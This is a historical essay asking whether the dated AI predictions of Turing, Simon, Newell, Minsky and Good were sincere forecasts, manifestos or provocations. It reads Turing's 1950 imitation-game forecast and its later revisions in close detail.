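# Did the Founders of AI Mean Their Dated Predictions? Literal and Rhetorical Readings of Turing, Simon and Minsky

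## What did the founders predict, and how can the predictions be read?

Artificial intelligence got its name in the mid-1950s, when four scientists proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire on getting machines to use language, form concepts and solve problems that only people could then solve. In the years before and after that summer, several founders of the field made dated predictions, saying in public when they expected particular successes. Most of the predicted events did not happen by their dates, and critics have cited the predictions ever since as a reason to distrust experts who forecast AI. This criticism assumes that the founders meant the dates as forecasts, but people can also use a date to launch a research programme, or to provoke an audience of philosophers, psychologists or managers into taking an idea seriously.

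### The authors and their dates

In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who conceived the universal machine, a single machine that can imitate any other, asked whether machines can think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to answer by surveying how people use the word "think", and he replaced the question with a game. In the imitation game, an interrogator puts typed questions to a computer and a human being and tries to tell which is which. The paper's sample questions include a request for verse, which the witness declines; a chess problem; and a sum, which the witness answers after half a minute and gets wrong by a hundred. Turing's dated prediction was about how well computers would play this game in about fifty years.

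Herbert Simon and Allen Newell worked together at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and Newell also worked for the RAND Corporation. They shared the Turing prize, computing's highest honour, in 1975, and Simon won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reproduces long extracts from the address that made their predictions famous. By the time of that address, they and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a heuristic program that discovered proofs of mathematical theorems. A heuristic program searches for solutions by rules of thumb, so unlike a fixed procedure it is not guaranteed to find one.

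The mathematician Marvin Minsky returned to Harvard in 1954 as a Junior Fellow and, according to the Academy of Achievement, spent the next four years on mathematical models of thought. He was one of the four organisers of the Dartmouth summer and later worked at MIT. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) explained why rules of thumb are useful. A programmer who does not know how to solve a problem can have the machine try candidate solutions, but a straightforward search is enormously inefficient. A chess program that followed every legal line of play would never finish. One that follows only captures, checks and a few other promising moves may finish in time, but it may also miss the best move.

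Between 1950 and 1970, Turing, Simon and Minsky made dated predictions about machine intelligence on at least six occasions, counting a magazine quotation that Minsky disowned. The wording of the later predictions comes from Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation.

| Author | Year | Occasion | Audience | Time allowed | Event |
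|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Article in the journal *Mind* | Philosophers and psychologists | About fifty years | Computers do well in a five-minute imitation game |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, Pittsburgh | Operations researchers | Ten years | Computer is chess champion, proves an important new theorem, writes music of aesthetic value; most psychological theories take the form of programs |
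| Simon | 1960 | Talk on automation and jobs | People concerned with management | Twenty years | Machines capable of any work a man can do |
| Minsky | 1961 | Remarks on machine problem solving | Listeners who knew of Simon's work | "Our lifetime" | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence |
| Minsky | 1967 | Opening pages of a book on the theory of computation | Students of computing | A generation | Problem of creating AI substantially solved |
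| Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | Quotation in *Life* magazine | General public | Three to eight years | Machine with the general intelligence of an average person |

The six forecasts were of different things. Turing's date was for a conversation game, and Simon and Newell's was for four particular feats. Dated forecasts of something like human-level AI, meaning a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, began only in 1960. Simon and Newell's 1957 address also claimed that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind, but it placed this in a "visible future" and named no year. Critics have quoted this undated claim as readily as the dated ones. A quarter of a century later, a piece in The New York Review of Books gave it as the only example needed of computer enthusiasts' boasts.

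### Three readings, and how they overlap

On the literal reading, the author believed the event would probably happen by the date given. On the manifesto reading, the author used the date to announce a research programme and its ambition, more as a goal than a forecast. On the provocation reading, the author meant the date to make an audience take a claim seriously or answer it.

More than one of these three readings can be true of the same prediction. The literal reading concerns what the author believed, and the provocation reading concerns the effect he wanted to have on an audience. People often try to move an audience by telling it something they believe. A doctor who tells a smoker that he will be dead in ten years wants to frighten him, and may well think it true. Evidence that a founder thought the event unlikely by the date he gave would therefore refute the literal reading, but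 proof that he wanted to provoke would not.

The manifesto reading comes closer to competing with the literal one, because someone whose date is more a goal than a forecast presumably has less confidence in it than the literal reading requires. Both readings can still be true of the same prediction, since a researcher may set herself a ten-year goal because she thinks ten years will be enough. It is also possible that the author felt generally optimistic, picked a round number to express it, and never asked himself how likely the number was. In that case the literal reading is false, even though the author was sincere.

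A charitable reader chooses, from the readings a text allows, the one that makes its author most reasonable. Once a prediction has failed to come true by its date, such a reader will tend to interpret it as a manifesto or a provocation. This is a reason to look for evidence of what the author meant that does not depend on the failure.

### Content and force

A prediction's content is what its author says will happen, and its force is how confidently, and for what purpose, the author says it. A bookmaker might say "within ten years a computer will be the world chess champion" while offering odds, a laboratory director while asking for money, and a dinner guest to provoke a grandmaster. The content is the same each time, so all three predictions will turn out right or all three wrong, but only the bookmaker has said how likely he thinks it is.

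Turing's prediction includes a percentage that is easily mistaken for his confidence in the prediction. He expected that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, describe this as an estimated pass rate of 30 per cent by the year 2000. Both figures are about how often the machine would fool people. Turing gave no probability that such a machine would exist by 2000.

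The dispute over Simon's 1960 sentence is mainly about what he was predicting. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind, since in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in several kinds of work. For the quotation in *Life*, the first question is whether Minsky said it at all. The journalist, Darrach (1970), reported that Minsky told him this "with quiet certitude", but Minsky denied it. If Minsky didn't say it, none of the three readings applies.

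### Timelines and plans

Armstrong and his co-authors count every falsifiable statement about the future of AI as a prediction and sort these into four types. Timelines give dates for particular milestones, and their first example is Turing's. Scenarios are conditional, such as the claim that mass unemployment will follow if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Plans predict that a certain course of action will reach its goal if somebody decides to carry it out. Their example is building an AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan. The fourth type covers obstacles to particular approaches and general statements about the field.

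A plan, unlike a timeline, predicts a result only if certain work is done, and it remains a plan even when it has a deadline. The Dartmouth proposal scheduled ten men to work for two months and predicted a significant advance on one or more of its problems. Armstrong and colleagues class it as a plan because it described what a chosen group would achieve if the group met and did the work, so it would not have been wrong if nobody had funded the summer.

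A plan in this sense, unlike a manifesto, is still a prediction and can fail, whereas a goal can go unmet without anyone having made a false forecast. Armstrong and colleagues judge that the Dartmouth proposal failed badly, even though they think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955. They sort statements by form, which does not settle what the speakers believed. By form, Simon and Newell's four predictions would be timelines, since they give events and a deadline with no "if", apart from an exception in case the rules of chess bar a computer from competing. But Simon and Newell were also building the programs, so their dates had a plan behind them even though the wording does not show it.

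A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 1*, the web version of the Dartmouth analysis, argued that the proposal was more like an industrial project estimate, with a scope, a workforce and a schedule, than an ordinary prediction. He thought it should be compared with other ambitious projects, such as Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer programme. He added that most such estimates start from the deadline and the budget and bend the data to fit, when they should start from the scope and the risks. This is only a web comment, but it describes a case the three readings can miss, in which an author believes a date that comes more from the needs of the project than from any study of the problem.

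### Good's guess of 1959

At least one forecast of the period gave a range and a condition instead of a single date. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, lectured at an IBM research laboratory in December 1958, and IBM printed the lecture the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good (1959) guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That is about 13 to 30 years, or from about 1972 to 1989 if counted from 1959. The guess assumed that someone would build such a brain within the next hundred years, which he thought "odds on", or more likely than not.

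Good's twenty-year estimate was conditional on success within the century, which he called "odds on". Suppose, for illustration, that "odds on" meant 60 per cent, and that if success came within the century, he thought it equally likely to come before or after the twenty-year mark. He then gave a useful artificial brain by 1979 a chance of 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. On these figures, anyone who reports that Good predicted AI within twenty years presents a 30 per cent chance as a probable event.

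Good said he was guessing because deciding how much to spend on artificial brains requires estimating the probability of various degrees of success. He listed considerations on both sides. Against success, he put the vast number of neurons in the human cortex and the time and territory that evolution had needed. In its favour, he put the speed and reliability of electronic parts, perhaps a million times faster than neurons within ten years; the wastefulness of natural evolution compared with selection under intelligent control; and the limited success that programmers had already had in simulating intelligence. These considerations bear on whether the project would succeed, but the number twenty does not follow from them.

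Good guessed again in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in a 1962 collection of scientists' speculations. He named 1978 and put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about 500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He granted that he might be wrong and that machines might get no further than being "fantastically useful" for finding information. By Muehlhauser's account, Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, was more probable than not within the twentieth century, and in 1970 he moved to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. So he put the event twenty years away in 1959 and twenty-four years away in 1970. He had changed how he described the event, but he probably saw little difference, since he thought in 1959 that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it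 was nearly good enough to design a better one.

Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which Muehlhauser dates to 1965, by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He was both urging people to build it and estimating when they would, which makes the paper about as clear a case of overlapping purposes as the period offers.

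### Evidence that can tell the readings apart

The predictions can be read first by their wording. "May surpass" commits a speaker to less than "will", and "I am convinced" to more than "my guess". Good's ranges show that a scientist of the 1950s could state his uncertainty if he wanted to. So does a 1960 remark by the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, quoted by Muehlhauser. Licklider calculated that an Air Force study group's estimate left fifteen years for a certain stage of computing, then said that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. A flat "within ten years" therefore looks like a choice. But Good had a professional interest in probability, and most people do not talk as he did. People can also hedge out of politeness or make flat statements out of habit. Wording is good evidence of what an author was prepared to be held to in public, but much weaker evidence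 of his private confidence.

A prediction's occasion and audience can give the speaker a reason to exaggerate, but they don't show that he did. Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) began as an after-dinner speech, which invites boldness, and the printed version used a joke from Genesis about Jacob's voice and Esau's hands to explain that Simon had spoken for both men. But Simon also told the diners that he did not aim to surprise or shock them, and a professional journal published the address within a few months. Why a speaker made a prediction is also a separate question from what effect it had. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing, called the 1950 paper propaganda, which is testimony about purpose. Good thought in 1962 that the paper had probably provoked some of the early work on learning machines, but that is a claim about its effect, which would have been the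 same whatever Turing believed about the date.

The mathematician Richard Bellman mocked the 1957 predictions in *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958), which offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism" of never making negative predictions. An acquaintance of Simon's recalled, in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, that he laughed at the chess prediction because he knew too much about chess. Both men evidently took the date as a forecast, so it was at least natural to hear it as one. The acquaintance placed the prediction in a presidential address of 1956, whereas the printed record places it at a banquet in November 1957, but he may still have remembered his own reaction correctly.

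A third check is whether the date fits what the author was saying elsewhere at about the same time. The *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, which Minsky's institution addressed to the research agency of the US Defense Department, admitted that existing programs hardly approached the competence of a small child on tasks that call for understanding space, time or people's desires. That fits poorly with a prediction of a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. It does not strictly contradict the prediction, since someone can think current programs are weak and still expect rapid progress, and a funding proposal is written for a different audience. A clash of this kind gives reason to doubt either that the author believed the date or that he ever gave it, but does not show which.

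A prediction is more likely to be literal if its author gives reasons for the date, because few people work out the date of a slogan. Reasons to think a thing possible are common in these texts, but reasons to expect it in ten years and not forty are much rarer. The absence of such reasons is weaker evidence, because twenty years may be the number that comes to mind when people believe in something and have no way of dating it. Armstrong and colleagues found 95 timelines for AI in a database of predictions made between 1950 and 2012, and over a third of them put its arrival 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala had reported the same cluster among both experts and non-experts in an earlier paper. Good's prediction of twenty years and Simon's 1960 prediction of twenty years both fall inside it.

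The last kind of evidence is what the predictors did afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues would judge a prediction only by what its author wrote at the time and ignore later justifications, because people unconsciously edit their memories until they remember having been right. The rule seems too severe for anything an author did before he could know the outcome. Good's revised dates are useful evidence that he treated them as estimates. *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (Simon and Newell, 1958) is useful evidence too. It appeared in the same volume of the journal as Bellman's criticism, when nearly all of the ten years still lay ahead, and set out to answer one by one the charges that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. For recollections decades later the rule seems about right, and Simon's own later reply is consistent with it. When the philosopher William Rapaport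 asked him for a citation for the chess prediction, Simon (1998) replied that the four predictions had nothing to do with Turing's test, and that anyone who wanted to understand the reasons for them should read the entire 1958 article.

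## How firm was Turing's figure of fifty years?

Turing made his dated prediction in the 1950 paper just before he answered nine objections to thinking machines. He introduced it as an account of his own beliefs that would "simplify matters for the reader". None of the nine objections is that fifty years is too short, and his replies do not depend on the date. He was defending the claim that some imaginable digital computer could do well in the imitation game, which would be just as true if the computer took five hundred years to arrive.

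### The two predictions of 1950

Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" programmers would be able to make a computer with storage for about 10⁹ binary digits play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a "70 per cent" chance of making the right identification "after five minutes of questioning". Strictly, he predicted only that such programming would be possible. If everyone had lost interest in computers in 1960, his prediction would have been very hard to check, but it would not have been false.

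The same paragraph contains a second prediction, about language. Turing thought the question whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, but he believed that by the end of the century educated opinion and the use of words would have changed enough for people to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People might not talk that way even if the machines arrived on time, or might get used to doing so without them. Turing had called it absurd to settle the original question by an opinion poll, but a poll would be a fair way to check this prediction.

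Turing put no date on human-level AI, though near the end of the paper he wrote of his hope that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

### Why 70 per cent is not a pass mark

An interrogator who guessed which witness was the machine would be right half the time, so a machine that played perfectly would hold interrogators to 50 per cent. At 70 per cent they are still doing better than chance. Turing was forecasting how well machines would play by about 2000. He did not say that fooling interrogators in thirty games out of a hundred would be enough for a machine to count as thinking.

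Turing set the standard for passing earlier in the paper. He first described the game with a man and a woman as the witnesses, where the man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman. He then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" with a machine in the man's place. The philosopher Jack Copeland argues, in an introduction to Turing's paper, that the game between the man and the woman sets the rate the machine has to match. If so, the standard depends on how often men succeed in passing for women, which Turing did not estimate. A machine that fooled the interrogator in 30 games out of a hundred would pass if men did so in 20, but fail if they did so in 45. So the machine Turing expected by 2000 might or might not have passed his test.

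In *The Essential Turing* (Turing, 2004), his edited collection of Turing's main writings, Copeland complains that people often misquote the prediction. Some say Turing forecast that artificial intelligence indistinguishable from human intelligence would exist by the turn of the century. Others reverse the percentage, so that computers deceive the interrogator 70 per cent of the time. That would be a very strange forecast, because interrogators who were right only 30 per cent of the time would be doing worse than chance, and the machine would have to seem more human than the human being.

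The five-minute limit also makes the task easier than it sounds. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness takes about thirty seconds to do a sum. A machine that paused that long before every answer would face fewer than ten questions in five minutes, since typing also takes time.

### Storage and speed

Turing included a storage figure because of what he called the universality of digital computers, which means that any of them can imitate any other machine that works in separate steps, given enough storage, enough speed and the right programme. Whether a computer can play the imitation game therefore depends on these three requirements, all of which he discussed in the last section of the paper. He warned readers there that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature".

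Turing reported that estimates of the human brain's storage capacity ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he inclined to the lower values. He believed that higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of this, and that most of the rest probably held visual impressions. He wrote that he would be surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ digits, "at any rate against a blind man", presumably because a blind witness would have no store of visual memories for the machine to match. He gave the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as 2 × 10⁹, so his machine could have held about half of it.

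If the low estimates of the brain's storage are right, Turing's figure of 10⁹ is cautious, since it is a tenth of 10¹⁰ and he thought higher thinking used only a very small fraction. If the high estimates are right, it is one part in a million. Turing gave no evidence for preferring the low estimates. His biographer, Andrew Hodges, writes in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that Turing thought 10¹⁰ would be sufficient, but in the paper that number is the lowest estimate for the whole brain. Hodges also writes that the figure now seems ridiculously low for computer storage, which is true of either number.

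The machine then working at Manchester could store about 174,000 binary digits, and Turing's figure of 10⁹ was between five and six thousand times larger. He thought 10⁷ was already "a very practicable possibility", so engineers had fifty years to increase capacity a hundredfold. He doubted that the machines needed to be any faster, since the parts most like nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

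### The programming sum

Turing thought that the real difficulty was the programme, and here the fifty years come into his arithmetic. He produced about a thousand digits of programme a day. At that rate, he wrote, "about sixty workers, working steadily through the fifty years might accomplish the job", as long as "nothing went into the waste-paper basket". He did not show his working, but the numbers fit if the job is to fill the whole store by hand and nobody takes a day off:

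60 workers × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits a day = 1,095,000,000, or about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits.

With 250 working days a year the same team would write only 750 million digits, and Turing would have needed eighty people.

In this calculation, Turing took the fifty years as given, along with the size of the store and the speed of a programmer, and worked out the number of workers. Filling the store would take one person a million days, or about 2,740 years, and that work could be spread over any period by changing the number of workers.

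| Time allowed | Workers needed, at 1,000 digits a day and 365 days a year |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 274 |
| 20 years | 137 |
| 50 years | 55 |
| 100 years | 27 |

None of these teams is absurdly large, so Turing's calculation would have supported a prediction of ten years or a hundred years equally well. It is a useful answer to anyone who thinks the job is too big for any team to finish, but it gives no reason to expect the machine in 2000 rather than in 1960 or 2050.

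Even as a check on feasibility the sum is weak, because it assumes that the sixty workers know what to write. Turing admitted as much in a radio talk the following year, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951). He compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it if there were more. The paper stands for storage, which can be estimated, but a rate of a thousand digits a day cannot be used to estimate how long it takes to find out what to write.

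Straight after the sum, Turing remarked that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed instead programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that the programming would be easy, and he assumed that the education would take about as much work as a human child's. But he also said that nobody could expect to find a good child-machine at the first attempt. He had taught one such machine a few things himself, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. The date depends heavily on how many child-machines people would have to try before one worked, and Turing did not estimate that number.

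In 1950 "about fifty years" and "the end of the century" meant the same date, and Turing used the two phrases interchangeably. He probably chose fifty as a round number that also reached a landmark in the calendar, though he never said so. He could still have believed it. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". By telling readers when and how to check his claim, he treated it as a forecast. In the next lines he asked what steps people should take now to make the experiment succeed, as someone with a research programme would, which also gives some support to the manifesto reading.

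### Thirty years, fifty years, a hundred years

Turing also gave dates on at least three other occasions, one before the 1950 paper and two after it.

| Date | Occasion | Time allowed | Event | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1946 | Newspaper interview | 30 years | Asking the machine a question is as easy as asking a man | "possibly" |
| October 1950 | Paper in *Mind* | About 50 years | Average interrogator is right at most 70 per cent of the time after five minutes | "I believe" |
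| October 1950 | Paper in *Mind* | By the end of the century | People speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | "I believe" |
| May 1951 | BBC talk | By the end of the century | It is extremely difficult to guess whether a man or a machine is answering | "I think it is probable" |
| May 1951 | BBC talk | The next millennium | Machines think more intelligently than people | "If it comes at all" |
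| January 1952 | BBC discussion | At least 100 years | A machine stands a chance with no questions barred | "I should say" |

If the dates Turing gave in 1946, 1950 and 1952 were all for the same event, his forecast would have slipped from 1976 to 2000 and then to 2052 at the earliest, in a little over five years. In that case, he could hardly have had much confidence in it.

The 1946 date is the weakest evidence of these because it comes to us through a reporter. Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, a history of the arguments that led to the 1950 paper, quotes the *Daily Telegraph* of 7 November 1946. The newspaper had interviewed Turing and the physicist Douglas Hartree about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer then under construction near London. According to the reporter, Turing expected that people would one day, "possibly in 30 years", find it as easy to ask the machine a question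 as to ask a man. Hartree said in the same report that the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator.

Compared with Hartree's remark, Turing's sounds like a claim about the operator, who would one day be able to ask the machine a question without first working out a procedure for answering it. A machine could do this and still be easy to tell from a person. That makes it an easier target than the one Turing set in 1950, so an earlier date for it makes sense. The reporter may instead have meant that the machine would answer as well as a man would, and his summary is too short to show which reading is right. On either reading, Turing said only "possibly", so he committed himself to very little.

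The 1951 talk is much better evidence. The catalogue entry for its typescript, the Turing Archive's *AMT/B/5*, dates the broadcast to 15 May 1951, seven months after the paper appeared. Turing told listeners he thought it "probable" that by the end of the century programmers could make a machine answer typed questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether a man or a machine was answering. He added that this was only his opinion and that there was "plenty of room for others". By calling the outcome "probable", he attached a likelihood to the date, as the literal reading requires, though he gave no number. Even if Gandy is right that the 1950 paper was propaganda, Turing repeated the forecast in a different setting and called it his opinion.

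The 1951 wording is looser than the paper's, but it seems to describe a better machine, since someone who is right 70 per cent of the time, as the paper allowed, is not finding it "extremely difficult" to tell machine from human. On the radio Turing gave no time limit or percentage, and he may have been simplifying for listeners. His storage figures became vaguer too. In the talk he said imitating a human brain would probably take a machine "at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer". In January 1952 he put the capacity of the present machine at half a million digits. If he meant the same computer both times, a hundred times its size is 5 × 10⁷ digits, a twentieth of what he had allowed in 1950 for the game alone. The two statements are consistent because he said "at least", but it is hard to believe he was working from a careful estimate.

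Later in the same talk, he considered whether machines might come to think more intelligently than people. He said that "if it comes at all", it would almost certainly come "within the next millennium". So Turing expected a machine that could pass for a man in typed conversation in about fifty years, but allowed about a thousand years for one that would surpass us. Critics who treat the fifty years as his date for human-level AI have to explain why he allowed so much longer for machines to surpass us.

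The estimate Turing gave in 1952 is the hardest to reconcile with his others. On 10 January that year, the BBC recorded a discussion between Turing, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the mathematician Max Newman, Turing's colleague at Manchester. Turing described a version of the test in which jurors question one witness at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the machine must fool "a considerable proportion" of the jury. Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine could "stand any chance with no questions barred". Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

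Copeland thinks that this prediction concerns "success of a more substantial nature" than the one of 1950. He takes Turing to mean that it would be at least a century before jurors mistook a computer for a person as often as they mistook a man for a woman. In 1950 Turing had predicted only that interrogators would be wrong 30 per cent of the time after five minutes. If Copeland is right, the two predictions don't conflict, because the later date is for the harder feat.

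Newman, however, asked when a machine would stand any chance at all, not when scores would be equal. A machine that fools 30 per cent of interrogators would seem to have a chance. The phrase "no questions barred" does not mark a clear difference either. The 1950 game already let the interrogator ask about almost any field of human endeavour, and earlier in the 1952 discussion, when Braithwaite asked whether the questions had to be sums, Turing said they could be anything.

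Still, the tests of 1950 and 1952 differed. Newman proposed to write questions himself, and he was one of the people in Britain who knew most about computers. Turing's 1950 prediction was for an average interrogator, and in 1952 he wanted no experts on machines in the jury. He also set no five-minute limit in 1952. The jury version is probably harder for the machine, according to Copeland, because jurors who see one witness at a time are so determined not to be fooled that they take people for machines. In one such contest, in January 2000, jurors took people for machines ten times and never took a computer for a person.

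So Turing could consistently have believed both that a machine would do fairly well in five-minute tests against ordinary people by 2000 and that it would have no real hope against Newman before 2052. That is probably the better reading, but he may instead have become more pessimistic since May 1951, or have been agreeable to a colleague who had practically supplied the answer. The only text is a BBC script that nobody had checked against the broadcast, and Turing's "I should say" is a phrase people use when giving a number they have just thought of.

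Soon after Turing gave his figure of a hundred years, Jefferson told him that he had spoken "with great confidence" and made it all sound fairly easy. Jefferson added that people had been saying since Descartes that an artificial replica of man was only a few years away, "perhaps 3 or 4 or maybe 50".

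## Was Turing's 1950 paper propaganda, and does that weaken the date?

Robin Gandy, one of Turing's closest friends and his only doctoral student, recalled in a chapter published in 1996 that Turing intended the 1950 paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda". According to Gandy, Turing thought it was time for philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously that computers were more than calculating engines and could behave intelligently. Gandy added that Turing wrote the paper quickly and with enjoyment, unlike his mathematical papers, and read passages aloud to him "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". If Gandy's account is right, the fifty-year prediction may also have been partly playful.

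### What Gandy remembered

Gandy was well placed to know Turing's intentions, but his recollection was published forty-six years after the event. The chapter comes from the proceedings of a 1990 colloquium at the University of Sussex, according to a review of the proceedings, *The Legacy of Alan Turing, Volumes 1 and 2*. Nobody can check his account against Turing's drafts, because the typescript is lost. But Gandy died in 1995, five years before Turing's date, so although he may have suspected that the forecast would fail, he was not making excuses for one that already had.

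Gandy did not mention the date or record which passages made Turing giggle. There are many candidates. Turing wrote that someone might make a machine enjoy strawberries and cream, but that the attempt would be idiotic. He also wrote that other children would make fun of a child-machine if it went to school. The paragraph containing the prediction has no jokes. The most relevant detail for the date is probably that Turing wrote quickly. This fits his programming calculation, in which he took the fifty years as given and worked out how many programmers he would need. He could have believed the round number, but he is unlikely to have spent long working it out.

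Gandy's own chapter also helps to show what he meant by "propaganda". The reviewer reports that Gandy used it to defend Turing's answer to people who cited Gödel's theorem against thinking machines. Gödel proved that any sufficiently powerful logical system, if it is consistent, contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within the system. Critics inferred that human minds can do things that no machine can. Turing replied that the theorem restricts only machines that never make mistakes, and that intelligence does not require infallibility. Gandy evidently thought this a good argument, so he can hardly have meant that Turing's case was a sham. He also described Turing as wanting to persuade people "that this was so", which implies that Turing believed it himself.

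### The opponents of 1949

Gandy did not name the philosophers, mathematicians and scientists Turing wanted to persuade, but Gonçalves argues that the most important were Douglas Hartree, Michael Polanyi and Geoffrey Jefferson, and that the 1950 paper was essentially a reply to challenges they had made the year before. All three were Fellows of the Royal Society and held more senior posts than Turing, who was then a Reader at Manchester.

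Hartree, the physicist who had been interviewed with Turing in 1946, published a book on calculating machines around June 1949. He wrote that the designer and the operator had to do all the thinking beforehand, because a machine could only follow their instructions. He quoted Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Hartree did allow that someone might one day build a machine that learned. Turing proposed building one. He had already called for a machine that could learn from experience in a 1947 lecture, and in 1950 he added that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

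Polanyi, a chemist who had become a professor of social studies, opened a seminar on the mind and the computing machine at Manchester on 27 October 1949. He used Gödel's theorem to argue that people can solve problems that machines cannot. Turing answered in the paper that any particular machine has limits, but that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. Polanyi also distinguished the rules of a logical system from whatever governs our own behaviour. Gonçalves thinks this led Turing to discuss the argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells them what to do in every situation. Turing agreed that there is no such set of rules, even for traffic lights, but said people might still obey laws of nature that determine what they do.

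In a London lecture on 9 June 1949, the neurosurgeon Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied in the paper that, by this standard, nobody could know that another person was thinking either, and that we get round this by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination in which a machine has written a sonnet and must defend its choice of words. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", the machine answers that the line wouldn't scan.

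Turing had first responded to Jefferson by telling a reporter from *The Times* that he did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets, though the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet by a machine. An editorial in the *British Medical Journal* commented, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". Yet the following year Turing used the example of a sonnet-writing machine in an argument in a philosophy journal. The remark about the machine reader was a joke, but Turing meant what he said about sonnets, so it would have been a mistake to discount the whole reply because it was funny.

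Gonçalves's case is strongest for Hartree and Jefferson, whom Turing quoted by name. In his copy of Jefferson's lecture, Turing also marked two passages in pencil, the demand for a sonnet and an account of Descartes's idea that conversation would expose a machine posing as a human being. The evidence about Polanyi is thinner, mainly rough notes from the seminar and what Polanyi wrote nine years later. Turing had described a chess version of his test in 1948, and Gonçalves suggests that he changed to conversation because Polanyi thought chess unimpressive, since its rules can be written down. Gonçalves's most speculative suggestion is that the game between the man and the woman was Turing's answer to Jefferson's remark that a real tortoise would soon find a mechanical one "a disappointing mate". Turing never mentioned the tortoise, and he did not mark that passage.

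The three men doubted that a machine could think, or said what it would have to do before they would agree that it did. None of these challenges was about time, so "in about fifty years" does not answer them. When *The Times* gave Turing the chance to put a date on his claims, he said only that it might take years to settle down to the new possibilities.

If Turing added the date in 1950 to provoke these opponents, the year 2000 was an odd choice, because Jefferson would have been 114 by then and Hartree 103. A prediction for ten years ahead would have been more provocative. A distant date does protect its author from being proved wrong for decades, but Turing would have been only 88 in 2000 and might have lived to see the result.

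### Was the test itself a joke?

Scholars still disagree about whether Turing was proposing a real experiment. Gonçalves counts Copeland and the philosophers Daniel Dennett and James Moor among those who think he was. Dennett wrote in 1984 that the test, as Turing conceived it, was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". By 1997, after his experience with the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, he was complaining that the test was too difficult for the real world and needed "too much Disney and not enough science". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot sides with Copeland, but starts from Turing's 1948 remark that the idea of intelligence is "emotional". Turing meant that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

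Copeland quotes Gandy's testimony at the start of his introduction to Turing's paper and then defends the test as a serious criterion, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two of the Dartmouth organisers, objected in 1956 that a machine could pass without thinking by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation. Copeland replies that no real machine could store such a table and search it in a reasonable time, and that Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, a machine that plays the game well is thinking. If Copeland is right, the test is about machines that engineers might build, and it makes sense to ask when they will.

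Minsky took the opposite view in an interview, calling the test "a joke, sort of". He said Turing had offered it as one way to evaluate a machine and had never intended it as the way to decide whether a machine was really intelligent. This is compatible with admiring the rest of the paper, which Minsky called "brilliant" in the 1967 book that contains his own dated prediction. He also wrote there that Turing had satisfactorily refuted many of the objections to machine intelligence.

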